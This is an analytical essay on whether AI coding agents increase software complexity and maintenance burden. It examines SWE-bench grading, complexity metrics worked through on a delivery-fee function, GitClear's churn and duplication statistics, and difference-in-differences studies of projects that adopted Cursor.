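# Do AI Coding Agents Make Software More Complex and Harder to Maintain?

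## What complexity and maintenance burden mean, and the argument that agents raise them

A coding agent is an AI system that changes software with little or no help. It reads a codebase (all the source files behind a program), edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Older AI coding tools mostly completed the line or function a programmer was typing. The first assistant with agentic features appeared in 2024, and virtually all the major AI providers followed in the spring of 2025, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how projects on the code-hosting site GitHub adopted these tools. Some developers approve each action, while others hand the agent a bug report and get back a finished change.

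After an agent writes code, a person or another agent has to work with it. Engineers disagree about whether that code makes later work on the same software slower, more expensive or riskier. The disagreement is harder to settle because people use "big", "complex" and "hard to maintain" as if they meant the same thing.

A commit is a recorded set of changes to a codebase, and a pull request is a proposed set of changes that other people review before anyone merges it. Research on agents relies mainly on these records because agents tend to leave traces in them, such as a line that names the agent as co-author. *Agentic Much?* estimates adoption from such traces in 128,018 GitHub projects, and puts it at between 22% and 29% in February 2026. But when a developer commits an agent's work under their own name, it looks like human work, so some of the code counted as human in these comparisons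 was probably written by agents.

The best first-hand figure for the share of code that agents write comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* attributes more than 80% of the lines the company merged into production, as of May 2026, to its own model, Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code. An AI company is an extreme case, but across GitHub as a whole, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Both figures measure how much agents contribute and don't show whether the code is good.

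### How tests grade an agent's work

Most software projects have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software and check whether the result is correct. Tests are also the usual way to grade agents. The best-known example is SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and selected those that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. For each one, they ran the new tests on the old code, then again with the human developer's fix. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

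A model receives the issue and the old codebase, and has to produce a patch (a list of lines to add and remove). Two kinds of test grade the patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, which shows that the patch dealt with the issue. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must keep passing, which guards against regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. SWE-bench runs a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task. The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which every grading test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, but Anthropic now describes the benchmark as saturated. Later benchmarks cover other programming languages and longer tasks, though *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) notes that the Java version, for example, keeps the same rule for what counts as resolved.

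Under that rule, a patch's score doesn't depend on what its code looks like. Suppose the fix needs a slightly different version of an existing function. One agent extends the function, while another copies all 60 lines and changes two. If both patches pass, both get full marks. Jimenez and colleagues deliberately allowed solutions that differ from the human one, and I see no obvious flaw in the rule as a test of whether code works.

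A resolve rate doesn't measure how hard the next change will be. This gap also matters when test results are the score in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to raise that score.

### Debt, essence and decay

Programmers worried about working code that causes trouble later long before AI coding agents existed. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building a program to manage portfolios of short-term securities, the programmer Ward Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up a project if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. The danger is in not repaying it: "Every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt." Cunningham was describing code that customers found perfectly acceptable. Engineers now use "technical debt" to mean the extra future work created when a change meets today's need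 in a way that makes later changes harder.

*Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) gives the example of a feature that would take four days to add if the code had a clear structure, but takes six because the structure is confusing. The two extra days are the interest on the debt. A five-day cleanup would therefore save more time than it takes by the third such feature, but even confusing code isn't worth cleaning up if nobody will work on that part of the program again.

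In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself, so it isn't debt. Tax software, for example, is intricate because tax law is. Accidental complexity comes from how people build the program. Brooks mostly meant things like awkward languages and scarce machine time, but engineers have since widened the term to include needless structure in the code, and this wider sense is the one that matters for agents.

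Brooks also argued that complexity grows faster than size. When programmers find two parts alike, they merge them into one subroutine, so a larger program is a program with more *different* parts, and those parts interact. On this view even flawless growth has a price. (The argument also assumes that somebody does the merging. A codebase full of near-copies is larger without containing more ideas.)

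Meir Lehman studied how large programs change over the years. His 1980 law of increasing complexity, which the encyclopedia entry *Technical debt* quotes, holds that the complexity of a continually changing program "increases unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". Lehman was describing software written by human programmers, decades before agents. A codebase that grows more complex after its owners adopt an agent might therefore have done so anyway, and the increase proves little about the agent's effect without a comparison.

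### Four things that people run together

Size is how much code there is, usually measured in lines. Complexity is how intricate the code is, for instance how many branches it has and how deeply they nest. Maintainability is how easily and safely someone can understand and change the code later. Maintenance cost is what the owners spend on changing and repairing it.

Each can move without the others. A codebase can double in size because the product does twice as much. A short function can be fiendish. And maintenance cost depends on things outside the code, roughly like this:

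maintenance cost per year ≈ number of changes × average cost of a change + cost of regressions

Maintainability affects the average cost of a change and the number of regressions. It has no direct effect on how many changes the owners want or on the hourly cost of labor. A tidy module that changes every day may therefore cost much more to maintain than a badly written one that nobody edits, which costs almost nothing. Total maintenance costs can also fall while the code gets worse, if labor becomes cheaper.

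Of the four, size and complexity are easy to measure today, but maintainability can only be seen in future changes. Researchers therefore use proxies: complexity scores, duplicated code (identical or nearly identical blocks in more than one place), and static-analysis warnings (possible faults that a tool flags by reading code without running it). Counting a proxy by hand makes it easier to judge how far to trust it.

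### One function, counted by hand

This Python function sets a delivery fee. Empty orders cost nothing. Members pay no basic fee and everyone else pays 5. Parcels over 20 kilograms cost 10 more.

```python
def delivery_fee(order):
    fee = 0
    if order.items:
        if order.is_member:
            if order.weight > 20:
                fee = 10
        else:
            fee = 5
            if order.weight > 20:
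                fee = 15
    return fee
```

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. McCabe (1976) defined it on a graph in which the nodes are pieces of code and the edges are possible jumps between them. For a single function, it equals edges minus nodes plus two. A lone `if` has three nodes (the condition, the body and whatever follows) and three edges, so it scores 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. In practice, people count the decision points and add one. The delivery function has four `if` statements, so it scores 5. Tools differ on details. MathWorks' *Cyclomatic Complexity*, for example, leaves out "and" and "or" inside a condition, while some other tools count them. The delivery function has neither, so it scores 5 either way.

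McCabe's measure ignores size by design, so adding plain statements doesn't change it. It also ignores nesting, which is one reason *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021), a white paper from the code-analysis company SonarSource, proposes a rival measure. Campbell accepts that McCabe's measure works very well for testability but finds it unsatisfactory for maintainability. Cognitive complexity adds one point for each structure that interrupts straight-line reading, and another for each level of nesting around that structure. An `else` adds one point regardless of depth. In the delivery function, the check for items scores 1, the membership check 2, the first weight check 3, the `else` 1 and the second weight check 3, for a total of 10.

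Two changes simplify the code. The first is to check for empty orders at the top and return immediately, which removes a level of nesting from everything below. Both branches also test the weight and add the same 10, so the second change is to do that once.

```python
def delivery_fee(order):
    if not order.items:
        return 0
    fee = 0
    if not order.is_member:
        fee += 5
    if order.weight > 20:
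        fee += 10
    return fee
```

| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| Empty orders handled first | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Weight test merged as well | 9 | 4 | 3 |

These changes are refactoring, which means changing the internal structure of code without changing what it does. All three versions return the same fee for every order. The first step added a line to the function and didn't change its cyclomatic score, but most people would find the result easier to read. The second step removed some accidental complexity and lowered both scores. Nearly all the remaining complexity is essential, because the company has three rules.

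The final version is easier to change when the company raises the surcharge for heavy parcels from 10 to 12, because it needs one edit instead of two. In the original, a developer or agent who makes one edit and misses the other introduces a bug. Neither complexity score measures this risk directly. If the two weight tests had been in separate functions, each function would have looked simple.

The scores can overstate or understate how hard code is to read. For example, a `switch` statement (a list of cases, one of which runs) that turns a month's number into its name has twelve cases, each ending in a `break`. It scores 13 under MathWorks's rules, above the company's recommended limit of 10, although it is easy to read. Cognitive complexity gives the whole statement one point, which seems much more accurate.

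The opposite error is a low score for code that has not become simpler. Shape of Code's *McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* (2018) takes a function with four either-or choices in a row and moves each choice into its own small function. The main function's score drops from 5 to 1, and the four new functions score 2 each. The program still has sixteen possible routes, but the average score per function has fallen from 5 to 1.8 and the total has risen from 5 to 9. A study of this edit could therefore report improvement if it used the average, or decline if it used the total.

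SonarSource's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* calls high cognitive complexity scores strong predictors of future defects, but SonarSource invented the measure and builds it into its product. I would treat both scores as clues about maintainability, not measurements of it.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that agents raise the maintenance burden is plausible, but it depends on five premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

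1. Agents make codebases grow faster. Willison, in *Writing code is cheap now*, gives the reason to expect this: features that were never worth a developer's day become worth a prompt. A good test follows the same projects or firms before and after they adopt agents, and compares them with others that have not adopted yet. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use this design on 718 firms that took up AI tools at different times. For codebase growth the outcome to track is code that stays, because code that an agent writes and discards the same afternoon burdens nobody. If this premise fails, the rest of the argument can still go through, only more slowly.

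2. What agents add is more duplicated or more complex than human code doing the same job. The last four words are the hard part. Agents and people usually get different tasks, so a raw comparison of their commits mixes the author with the assignment. It is better to give both the same task, keep the solutions that pass the same tests, and compare those. SWE-bench tasks lend themselves to this, because each comes with the fix that a human developer wrote. Opinion is weaker evidence, and it dates quickly. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, without full consensus.

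3. Nobody cleans it up later. Lehman's law has an exception for exactly this work, and if people or agents remove the excess within a few weeks, the argument stops here. Testing the premise means following particular lines of agent-written code for months and recording who rewrites, merges or deletes them. The results need careful reading. Code may survive because it is good or because everyone is afraid to touch it. Code churn, meaning code that someone rewrites or deletes soon after it was written, may be tidying or may be the repair of mistakes. There is also a reason to doubt the premise in advance: as Willison points out, developers used to weigh every refactoring against the extra hour it took, and agents have made that hour much cheaper.

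4. The excess makes later changes costlier. Without this, the complexity scores are cosmetic. The cleanest test is an experiment with two versions of one program that behave identically, one tidy and one not. People or agents make the same change to both, and the researchers compare time, money and regressions. Project histories are less convincing here, because a product with a hard problem to solve will tend to have both complicated code and slow changes, and the essential complexity may explain both.

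5. Cheap agent labor does not cancel that cost. This one is ambiguous, and Fowler's example shows how. Suppose an agent does a day's work for a tenth of what a developer costs. The feature in the confusing codebase then costs the equivalent of 0.6 developer-days, and in a clean one it would cost 0.4. Maintenance has become far cheaper than the four days it used to take in clean code, *and* the mess still adds half again to the bill. Whether the cost has been "cancelled" depends on which comparison one cares about. The sum also leaves out people. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its agents produce more, and a reviewer's hour costs what it did before. So a fair test has to add up agent charges, review time and the cost of failures over the same period, for software that does the same things.

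## Code churn and duplication in commit histories

The best-known figures on AI and duplicated code come from one company, GitClear, which sells software that analyzes how developers change their code. Since 2024 it has published several studies of its own data that bear on two of the five premises: that agents add duplicated code, and that nobody cleans it up. The trends in these studies are large, but it is much less clear that AI caused them, and part of the apparent fall in refactoring may come from how GitClear calculates it.

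### What GitClear counts

*Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) defines GitClear's measures of code change. GitClear sorts each changed line into a category, such as added, deleted, moved or copied, and tracks churn separately.

- A moved line is one that a developer cuts and pastes into another file or function, with no change except to the space in front of it.
- A copied line ("copy/pasted" in GitClear's terms) is one that appears with identical content in several files or functions within a single commit. Bare keywords don't count.
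- A churned line is one that a developer pushes to the shared codebase and then reverts or substantially revises within two weeks.
- A duplicated block, which the later studies count, is a run of at least five meaningful lines that repeats elsewhere.

These definitions miss a lot of refactoring and copying. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring, but the cleanup of the delivery-fee function in the previous section would produce none, because no code moved out of the function. GitClear also counts copied lines only when the copies appear in the same commit. If an agent copies a 60-line function that has been in the codebase for years, only the new copy appears in the commit, so GitClear would count 60 added lines and no copied ones. Harding and Kloster acknowledge this limitation and guess that the true volume of copied lines might be double their count.

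### From 153 million lines to 623 million

The 2024 report covers 153 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2023, in a mixture of commercial and open-source projects. The main results are shares of all changed lines:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 39.2% | 39.5% | 41.0% | 42.3% |
| Deleted | 19.5% | 19.0% | 20.2% | 21.1% |
| Moved | 25.0% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
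| Copied | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Churned (overlaps the rows above) | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Developers were also revising younger code. The share of revised lines that were more than a month old fell from 25.5% in 2022 to 19.4% in 2023. Harding and Kloster concluded there was "little room to doubt" that AI assistants discourage code reuse.

Something besides GitHub Copilot, the leading assistant of the time, probably contributed to the fall in moved lines. Over half of the fall since 2021 came in 2022, when, by the report's assumption, only 5–10% of developers used Copilot. Even if a tenth of developers had stopped moving code altogether and everyone else had carried on as before, the share of moved lines would have dropped only to about 22% or 23%, but it dropped to 20.5%. Harding and Kloster also report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but they calculated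 it from a handful of yearly values and assumed levels of use. Almost any two quantities that rose every year would correlate about as well.

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines and to the end of 2024. Copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. In *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, Bowley reports that the share of moved lines fell below 10%, a steeper drop than Harding and Kloster had projected.

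The reported rise in duplication depends on the measure. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks during 2024, while GitClear's own headline was four times more "code cloning". The share of copied lines rose by only about half, from 8.3% in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024, according to Maric's (2026) summary. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* gives a share of 18%, but for 2025, so it may be a projection.

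Nearly all of this data comes from before the major AI providers released agents in 2025. It describes programmers who accepted suggestions as they typed or pasted in answers from a chatbot. The study that covers the agent period is the next one, which GitClear carried out with GitKraken, a maker of developer tools, on 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main results:

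- Duplicated blocks rose 81% from pre-AI levels.
- Moved code fell 70%.
- Rework of old code, meaning changes that update or remove code last touched more than 12 months earlier, fell 74% from 2023.
- Calls to other functions in new commits fell 35%, which suggests that new code makes less use of what is already there.
- Error masking rose 47%.

An 81% rise since before AI is hard to reconcile with an eightfold rise during 2024 alone, because both figures describe blocks of five or more lines. GitClear must have changed the baseline, the denominator or the method. The direction of these trends is therefore more trustworthy than their size. There are also signs that duplication has stopped getting worse. LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), a slide deck using GitClear data from October 2025, already showed an 80% rise in duplication. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding,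 told LeadDev in 2026 that duplication "didn't increase as much" in the latest data and that churn had risen only somewhat.

### Errors that nobody sees

Error masking needs an example. When a program meets an input it can't handle, it normally raises an error and stops, which is annoying but shows somebody where the problem is. Code can also catch the error and carry on:

```python
def safe_delivery_fee(order):
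    try:
        return delivery_fee(order)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If a nonmember's order arrives with no weight recorded, the original function fails when it compares the missing weight with 20. The wrapper turns that failure into free delivery, and the company may not find out until someone checks the accounts.

GitClear measures the density of constructs like this one: blocks that catch errors, operators that silently skip a missing value, and stubbed methods (placeholders with no real behavior). LeadDev argues that working out which inputs can occur takes time and tokens, so an AI model saves both by writing code that never raises an error. This is plausible, but catching an error is often correct, for example when a payment service times out and the program should try again. Harding concedes this when describing the burden on maintainers, who have to work out which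 error handling someone added for a reason.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human and AI-written functions in Python, Java and C, and finds the AI-written ones roughly half as long. It attributes this to models leaving out things like error handling, edge cases and input checks. The shorter functions don't necessarily contradict the trend. A model could easily write too many blanket catches, which take three or four lines each, and do too little careful checking of each input, which takes many more.

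### Shares and counts

Suppose a team changes 100 lines a week, 25 of which are moved lines. After it adopts AI, it still moves 25 lines a week, but its other changes triple from 75 lines to 225. Moved lines fall from 25% of all changed lines to 10%. Judged by that share alone, refactoring would seem to have fallen by 60%, although the team does as much of it as before.

Many of GitClear's figures are shares, and the press account of the newest ones mostly leaves out what they are shares of.

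| Figure | How GitClear counts it |
|---|---|
| Moved and copied lines, 2020–2024 | Share of all changed lines |
| Churn, 2020–2023 | Share of lines pushed |
| Age of revised code, 2020–2023 | Share of revised lines |
| Churned and copied lines by level of AI use, late 2025 | Lines per developer per week |
| Error masking, 2026 | Density in the code |
| Duplicated blocks, moved code, rework of old code and function calls, 2026 | LeadDev gives no denominator |

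If the 2026 figures are also shares, growth in total changes could explain the declines even if the underlying amounts stayed constant. The share of moved code would fall 70% if total changes grew to 3.3 times their old level. Total changes would have to reach 3.8 times their old level to explain the decline in rework of old code, but only about 1.5 times to explain the decline in function calls.

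Code seems unlikely to have tripled across GitClear's whole sample by 2024. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request at the companies it tracks grew by 64%, from 44 to 72 lines, between July 2025 and June 2026. But GitClear's own research list puts the rise in the median developer's productivity at just 9% from 2022 to 2025, though that figure concerns useful output, so raw lines may have grown faster. If code grew by 50%, a fall in the moved share from 25% to 10% would mean that developers moved 40% fewer lines. So refactoring of this kind probably did decline, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

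Growth also inflates the share of copied lines. If 8 of the team's original 100 lines were copies, tripling the code it writes raises that to 24 out of 250, or 9.6%, though the team copies no more per line it writes. Harding and Kloster's table shows something similar. With moved lines left out, copies made up 11.2% of the remaining changes in 2021 and 12.6% in 2023, a much smaller rise than in the table. The share of added lines fell from 53% to 51%, and the share of deleted lines stayed at 25%. For those years, the data show a sharp drop in moved lines and a modest rise in copying, but they do not show developers adding more and deleting less.

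If a quarter of changes are moves, this effect can raise the other shares by at most a third, even if other changes grow until moves are a negligible share of the total. Churn rose by more than that, from 3.6% to 5.5%. The share of copied lines did too, if Maric's figure of 12.3% is right.

A count of moved lines shows whether developers have stopped refactoring, but the share of moved lines is also useful because it gives a rough idea of whether refactoring is keeping up with new code. If a codebase grows three times as fast and the team does the same amount of tidying, each new line gets a third as much tidying. Whether that is a problem depends on how much tidying new code needs.

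### Who wrote the code, and what else changed

Even if refactoring did decline, AI might not be the cause. GitClear's yearly comparisons have no control group of similar teams that didn't use AI. Harding and Kloster took their estimates of Copilot use from published surveys, not from the commits they analyzed. Other things also changed after 2021. GitClear's mix of customers may have shifted, for example, and a sample with more young projects would show less work on year-old code because those projects have less of it.

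By 2026 GitClear could identify some AI-assisted commits, and it put them at a quarter of all commits. It is hard to attribute a 70% fall in moved code to a quarter of commits. Even if the AI-assisted commits moved no code and the rest carried on as before, the AI-assisted ones would have to contain 70% of all changed lines to reduce the overall share of moved code by 70%. They would then be about seven times as large as the others, on average.

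AI-assisted commits seem to be larger, but the best comparison here suggests a smaller gap. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) sampled 41 commits by the agent OpenHands and 58 human commits from the same projects. The agent added a median of 52 lines per commit, compared with 28 for the human commits, and deleted fewer. A few enormous commits could raise the average without much affecting the median, so a sevenfold difference in the average can't be ruled out. It seems more likely that GitClear missed a good deal of AI-written code, or that people changed how they write their own.

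Estimates of how much code AI writes vary widely. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) attributes only 1.9% of enterprise production code to AI. But production code includes everything that people wrote over many years, and a quarter of recent commits may be a small part of that. The report also finds that AI code scores lower on maintainability than human code, which fits GitClear's view, and that the gap widens as codebases grow.

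GitClear has a commercial interest in these findings. Harding and Kloster end by recommending tools that measure code quality, including GitClear's own, and managers who worry about hidden problems in their code are more likely to buy one. This is a reason to want the denominators, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The company has also published results that favor AI, most of them in a January 2026 report.

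### Developers who use AI heavily

*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) replaced surveys with usage records from Copilot, the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. It covers 2,172 developer-weeks (one person's work in one week) at commercial companies between September and December 2025. Harding sorted developers by how much they used AI and counted their lines per week, which avoids the growing-total problem.

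Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week, compared with 9 for non-users. Regular users also copied 4.1 times as many lines, but their output, averaged across several measures, was 4.2 times as high. They therefore copied about as much per unit of output as non-users and churned a little over twice as much.

Heavy AI users are different people from the developers they are compared with. Harding suggests that they are more often senior engineers, who already touch more of the codebase, and more often work at startups, where the median developer pushes 89% more durable code than at a large enterprise. People may also use AI more in weeks when they have few meetings and a lot to build. GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect* notes that nobody measured experience directly, so seniority is inferred from work patterns.

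Harding made one much better comparison, between developers' output and their own output in the same week a year earlier. Regular users' output had risen by about 25%. Most of the fourfold gap in output therefore either existed a year earlier or came from something other than a year of better AI tools. The same may well be true of the ninefold gap in churn, which comes from comparing different people.

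Churn is an ambiguous measure of code quality. In 2024, Harding and Kloster described it as work that was incomplete or wrong when the developer pushed it. Two years later, Harding called it "far from an 'unalloyed signal of bad code'" and listed various causes, including indecision about what the product should do. Some churn is waste, as when an agent misunderstands a request and somebody has to throw its work away. But a developer who accepts a clumsy first draft and simplifies it a few days later also produces churn, so a team that skips this cleanup has a better churn score even though its code is worse. This is the same cleanup that, according to the third premise, doesn't happen.

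Churn also depends on when developers push their code, because it counts only the revisions they make after pushing. Two developers can therefore end up with the same code but different amounts of churn. Regular AI users made 22.5 commits a week, compared with 4.3 for non-users, so their histories probably contain more unfinished versions.

GitClear uses "refactoring" in two incompatible senses. The January report applies the term to churned lines and concludes that heavier AI use goes with more of it, whereas the company's other reports take the fall in moved lines to mean that refactoring is collapsing. To tell useful churn from waste, someone would have to check whether the revisions fixed a fault, simplified the code or abandoned it.

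### When duplication does harm

Harding and Kloster call copied code perhaps the greatest "scourge" of long-term maintainability. An edit can miss one of the copies, as in the delivery-fee example, and the copies also drift apart. Harding told LeadDev that it "starts to get painful" when a codebase has five slightly different implementations of the same thing. Agents could make this worse if they miss the existing version and write a new one.

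A 2025 InfoWorld article, quoted on GitClear's press page, associates duplicated code blocks with 15% to 50% more defects. This doesn't show that duplication causes the defects, since teams in a hurry tend to copy more code and make more mistakes.

The best-known defense of duplicated code is Cory Kapser and Michael Godfrey's 2006 paper *"Cloning Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, which argues that copying is sometimes a reasonable design choice. For example, developers can try a risky change on a copy of a whole subsystem without endangering the version that people rely on. Merging duplicated code can also create extra work. If two countries charge the same sales tax this year, a programmer who merges the two calculations will have to separate them again when one country changes its rate.

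Duplicated code makes maintenance harder when the copies have to change together. The two weight tests in the delivery function do, because they implement one rule. Setup lines at the top of many tests often don't, and some repetition can be worthwhile to keep each test readable on its own. Regular AI users wrote four times as much test code as non-users, so some of their extra copied lines in Harding's figures may well be in tests. A count of repeated lines doesn't distinguish these cases, so an 81% rise in duplicated blocks could mean a serious increase in future work or a fairly small one.

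### AI-written and human code in the same projects

A more direct test of the second premise is to compare AI-written code with human code from the same project. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for GitHub projects up to the end of 2025. They searched for comments in which developers say they used AI, such as a note that ChatGPT generated the function below, and identified the function or file each comment referred to. In samples they checked by hand, the comment did attribute the code to AI for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

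For each piece of AI-written code, the researchers then looked for up to two pieces of human code of similar length, in the same project and language and nearby in the folder structure. The human code had to date from after the project had matured but before the first sign of AI in it. This left 36,855 AI-written functions and other small units, and 7,471 whole files.

Duplicates made up 27.57% of lines in the human files and 14.29% in the AI-written ones, the opposite of what GitClear's trend would suggest. Almost the entire gap came from duplication across files. Complexity was similar, with statistically significant but tiny differences on many of the 77 measures. The AI-written code also had fewer static-analysis warnings, at 10.04 per thousand lines compared with 13.56, although the rate of high-risk warnings was about the same.

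GitClear's claim about error masking has some support. Warnings about exception handling made up a larger share of all warnings for AI-written code. But only one of the two types flags errors that a program detects and then ignores, as in the free-delivery example. The other flags errors that nothing catches, which is nearly the opposite fault. AI-written code also had fewer warnings overall, so the actual difference is smaller than it looks.

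The raw numbers overstate how far this rebuts the claim that AI duplicates more code. Developers named ChatGPT most often, so much of the code probably came from chat windows, and agents may behave differently. Developers who mention AI use in a comment may also be more careful than those who don't. The commits in this dataset were smaller than human ones, while the OpenHands commits were larger, which suggests the two methods pick up different kinds of work.

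The search may also have missed some copies. Mao and colleagues worried that sampling two human files for each AI file would make human code look more duplicated, but human code still had more copies across files when they sampled only one. Their worry suggests that they looked for copies only among the sampled files, not throughout each project. If so, they could have missed an AI-written near-copy of an old human function, which is the kind of duplication people most expect from agents.

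The study's most important limit is that it matches AI-written and human code by length. If an AI tool writes 200 lines for a job that a person would do in 50, the study compares those 200 lines with other human code of about the same length, so it doesn't detect the excess. It can show that AI-written code is no more duplicated *per line*, but not whether AI uses more lines than it needs.

Comparing whole projects before and after they adopt an agent would detect that extra code. The next section covers such studies, including one that found no statistically significant change in duplication after projects adopted Cursor.

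## Complexity in projects that adopt coding agents

Open-source projects that adopt a coding agent become more complex than similar projects that don't, by about 40% in the best-known study. Most of that rise seems to come from the projects getting bigger. The code itself probably becomes more complex too, but by closer to 10%, and one standard analysis of the data shows no rise.

### Separating an agent's effect from ordinary growth

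Since software tends to grow more complex anyway, researchers need projects without an agent to compare against. A method called difference-in-differences compares how much the adopters changed with how much similar projects changed over the same months. Suppose two groups of projects have these average complexity scores:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt an agent | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
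| Similar projects that don't | 800 | 1,000 | +25% |

Without the agent, the adopters would have reached 1,250 if they had also grown by 25%. They reached 1,500, which is 20% higher, so the estimated effect of the agent is +20%. The groups don't have to start at the same level, because the method only compares changes.

That calculation assumes that without the agent, both groups would have changed at the same rate. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, and it can easily be false. For example, the adopters might have taken up an agent because they had just hired two developers and were about to build something large. If they would have grown by 40% anyway, they would have reached 1,400 without the agent, and its real effect would be only about 7%.

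Researchers can't test the assumption directly because they can't observe what the adopters would have done without the agent. Instead, they check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the months before adoption. Passing this check makes the assumption more believable, but it doesn't rule out a change that happens in the same month as adoption, such as the two new developers joining.

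Projects also adopt agents at different times, and older versions of the method sometimes compare later adopters with earlier ones, whose code the agent may already be changing. Most of the studies below avoid this by using a newer version. It fits a model only to months when a project had no agent, uses the model to predict what each adopter's code would have looked like in later months without the agent, and averages the differences between the actual and predicted values.

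### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study the code editor Cursor. Developers can give Cursor standing instructions in a configuration file, so the researchers searched GitHub for these files and dated adoption from the first commit that added or changed one. They kept projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), which left 806 that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors and 209 commits.

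To choose controls, they estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and its recent and past activity. They matched each adopter with up to three projects that never adopted Cursor but had a similar likelihood of doing so and the same main programming language. This gave 1,380 controls, but the main estimates use 801 adopters and 1,172 controls. The monthly data run from January 2024 to August 2025.

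Averaged over all the months after adoption, cognitive complexity was 41.6% higher than predicted and static-analysis warnings were 30.3% higher. Adopters also added 28.6% more lines a month than predicted, but nearly all of that increase came early. In the first month they added three to five times as many lines as predicted, and by the third month there was no significant gain. Commits followed the same pattern, at 55% above the prediction in the first month and 14.5% above it in the second.

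Complexity and warnings stayed high after the burst ended. Both are totals for the whole codebase, whereas lines added measures one month's work, so a burst of new code leaves the totals higher until somebody deletes or simplifies something. This shows that nobody undid the increase within the period, which is relevant to the third premise (that nobody cleans up), but it doesn't show that the code kept getting worse.

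The share of duplicated lines rose by 7.0%, which was not statistically significant. The standard error implies a range of roughly −2% to +17%, far below the 81% rise in duplicated blocks that GitClear reported. Both figures can be right. GitClear counts blocks of five lines, while SonarQube, the tool that He and colleagues used, usually requires ten statements or 100 tokens. The control projects could also use ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, and a rise in duplication that affected every project would cancel out of the comparison.

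A smaller sample of warnings gives some idea of the kind of code the projects were adding. After adoption, new warnings about complexity, such as deep nesting, rose from 7.6 to 22.9 per project per month, and those about naming conventions rose from 12.2 to 33.5. Warnings about logic errors rose much less, from 7.6 to 9.7, and warnings about outdated programming interfaces fell. He and colleagues treat the sample as descriptive because it is incomplete and has no control group. It suggests that most of the new warnings concern style and maintainability, and a smaller number concern likely bugs.

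The configuration file shows that somebody set Cursor up, but not how much anyone used it. In projects where the people who edited the file also made at least 80% of the commits, complexity and warnings rose more, as one would expect if Cursor caused the increases. The increases were smaller, but still present, when the researchers included only months with at least ten commits.

A more serious problem appears in the paper's appendix, where He and colleagues repeat the analysis with two other versions of difference-in-differences:

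| | Main method | Older method | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8%* |

*Not statistically significant.

All three methods show that adopters wrote more code, but the third shows no significant rise in complexity or warnings. It estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters before averaging, and many of those groups have fewer than 100 projects, so its results are noisy. Noise doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, though, because the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for complexity of about −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of 41.6%.

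The methods also differ in how they adjust for each project's size, contributors and popularity. The main one uses monthly values, while the third uses only values from before adoption. Economists disagree about which approach is better. He and colleagues prefer their main method, partly because it makes fuller use of the data, but they advise caution about the quality results. The 41.6% figure is less certain than its small standard error suggests.

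### How much of the rise is size

SonarQube adds up cognitive complexity across the whole codebase. The tidied version of the delivery-fee function scored 3. If the company adds a refund function that also scores 3, the total doubles to 6, although no function has become harder to read. So a 41.6% rise could mean 41.6% more code of the same kind, the same amount of code with more tangled logic, or a mixture of the two.

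To separate the two, He and colleagues fitted a second model that takes account of codebase size, the lines added that month and the previous month's complexity. Size turned out to matter most: a codebase that was 10% larger was about 8% more complex. With size held constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, so adopters had more of them because they had more code. Complexity was still about 9% higher. (The paper's discussion section gives 25% instead, but the coefficient in its results works out at 9%.)

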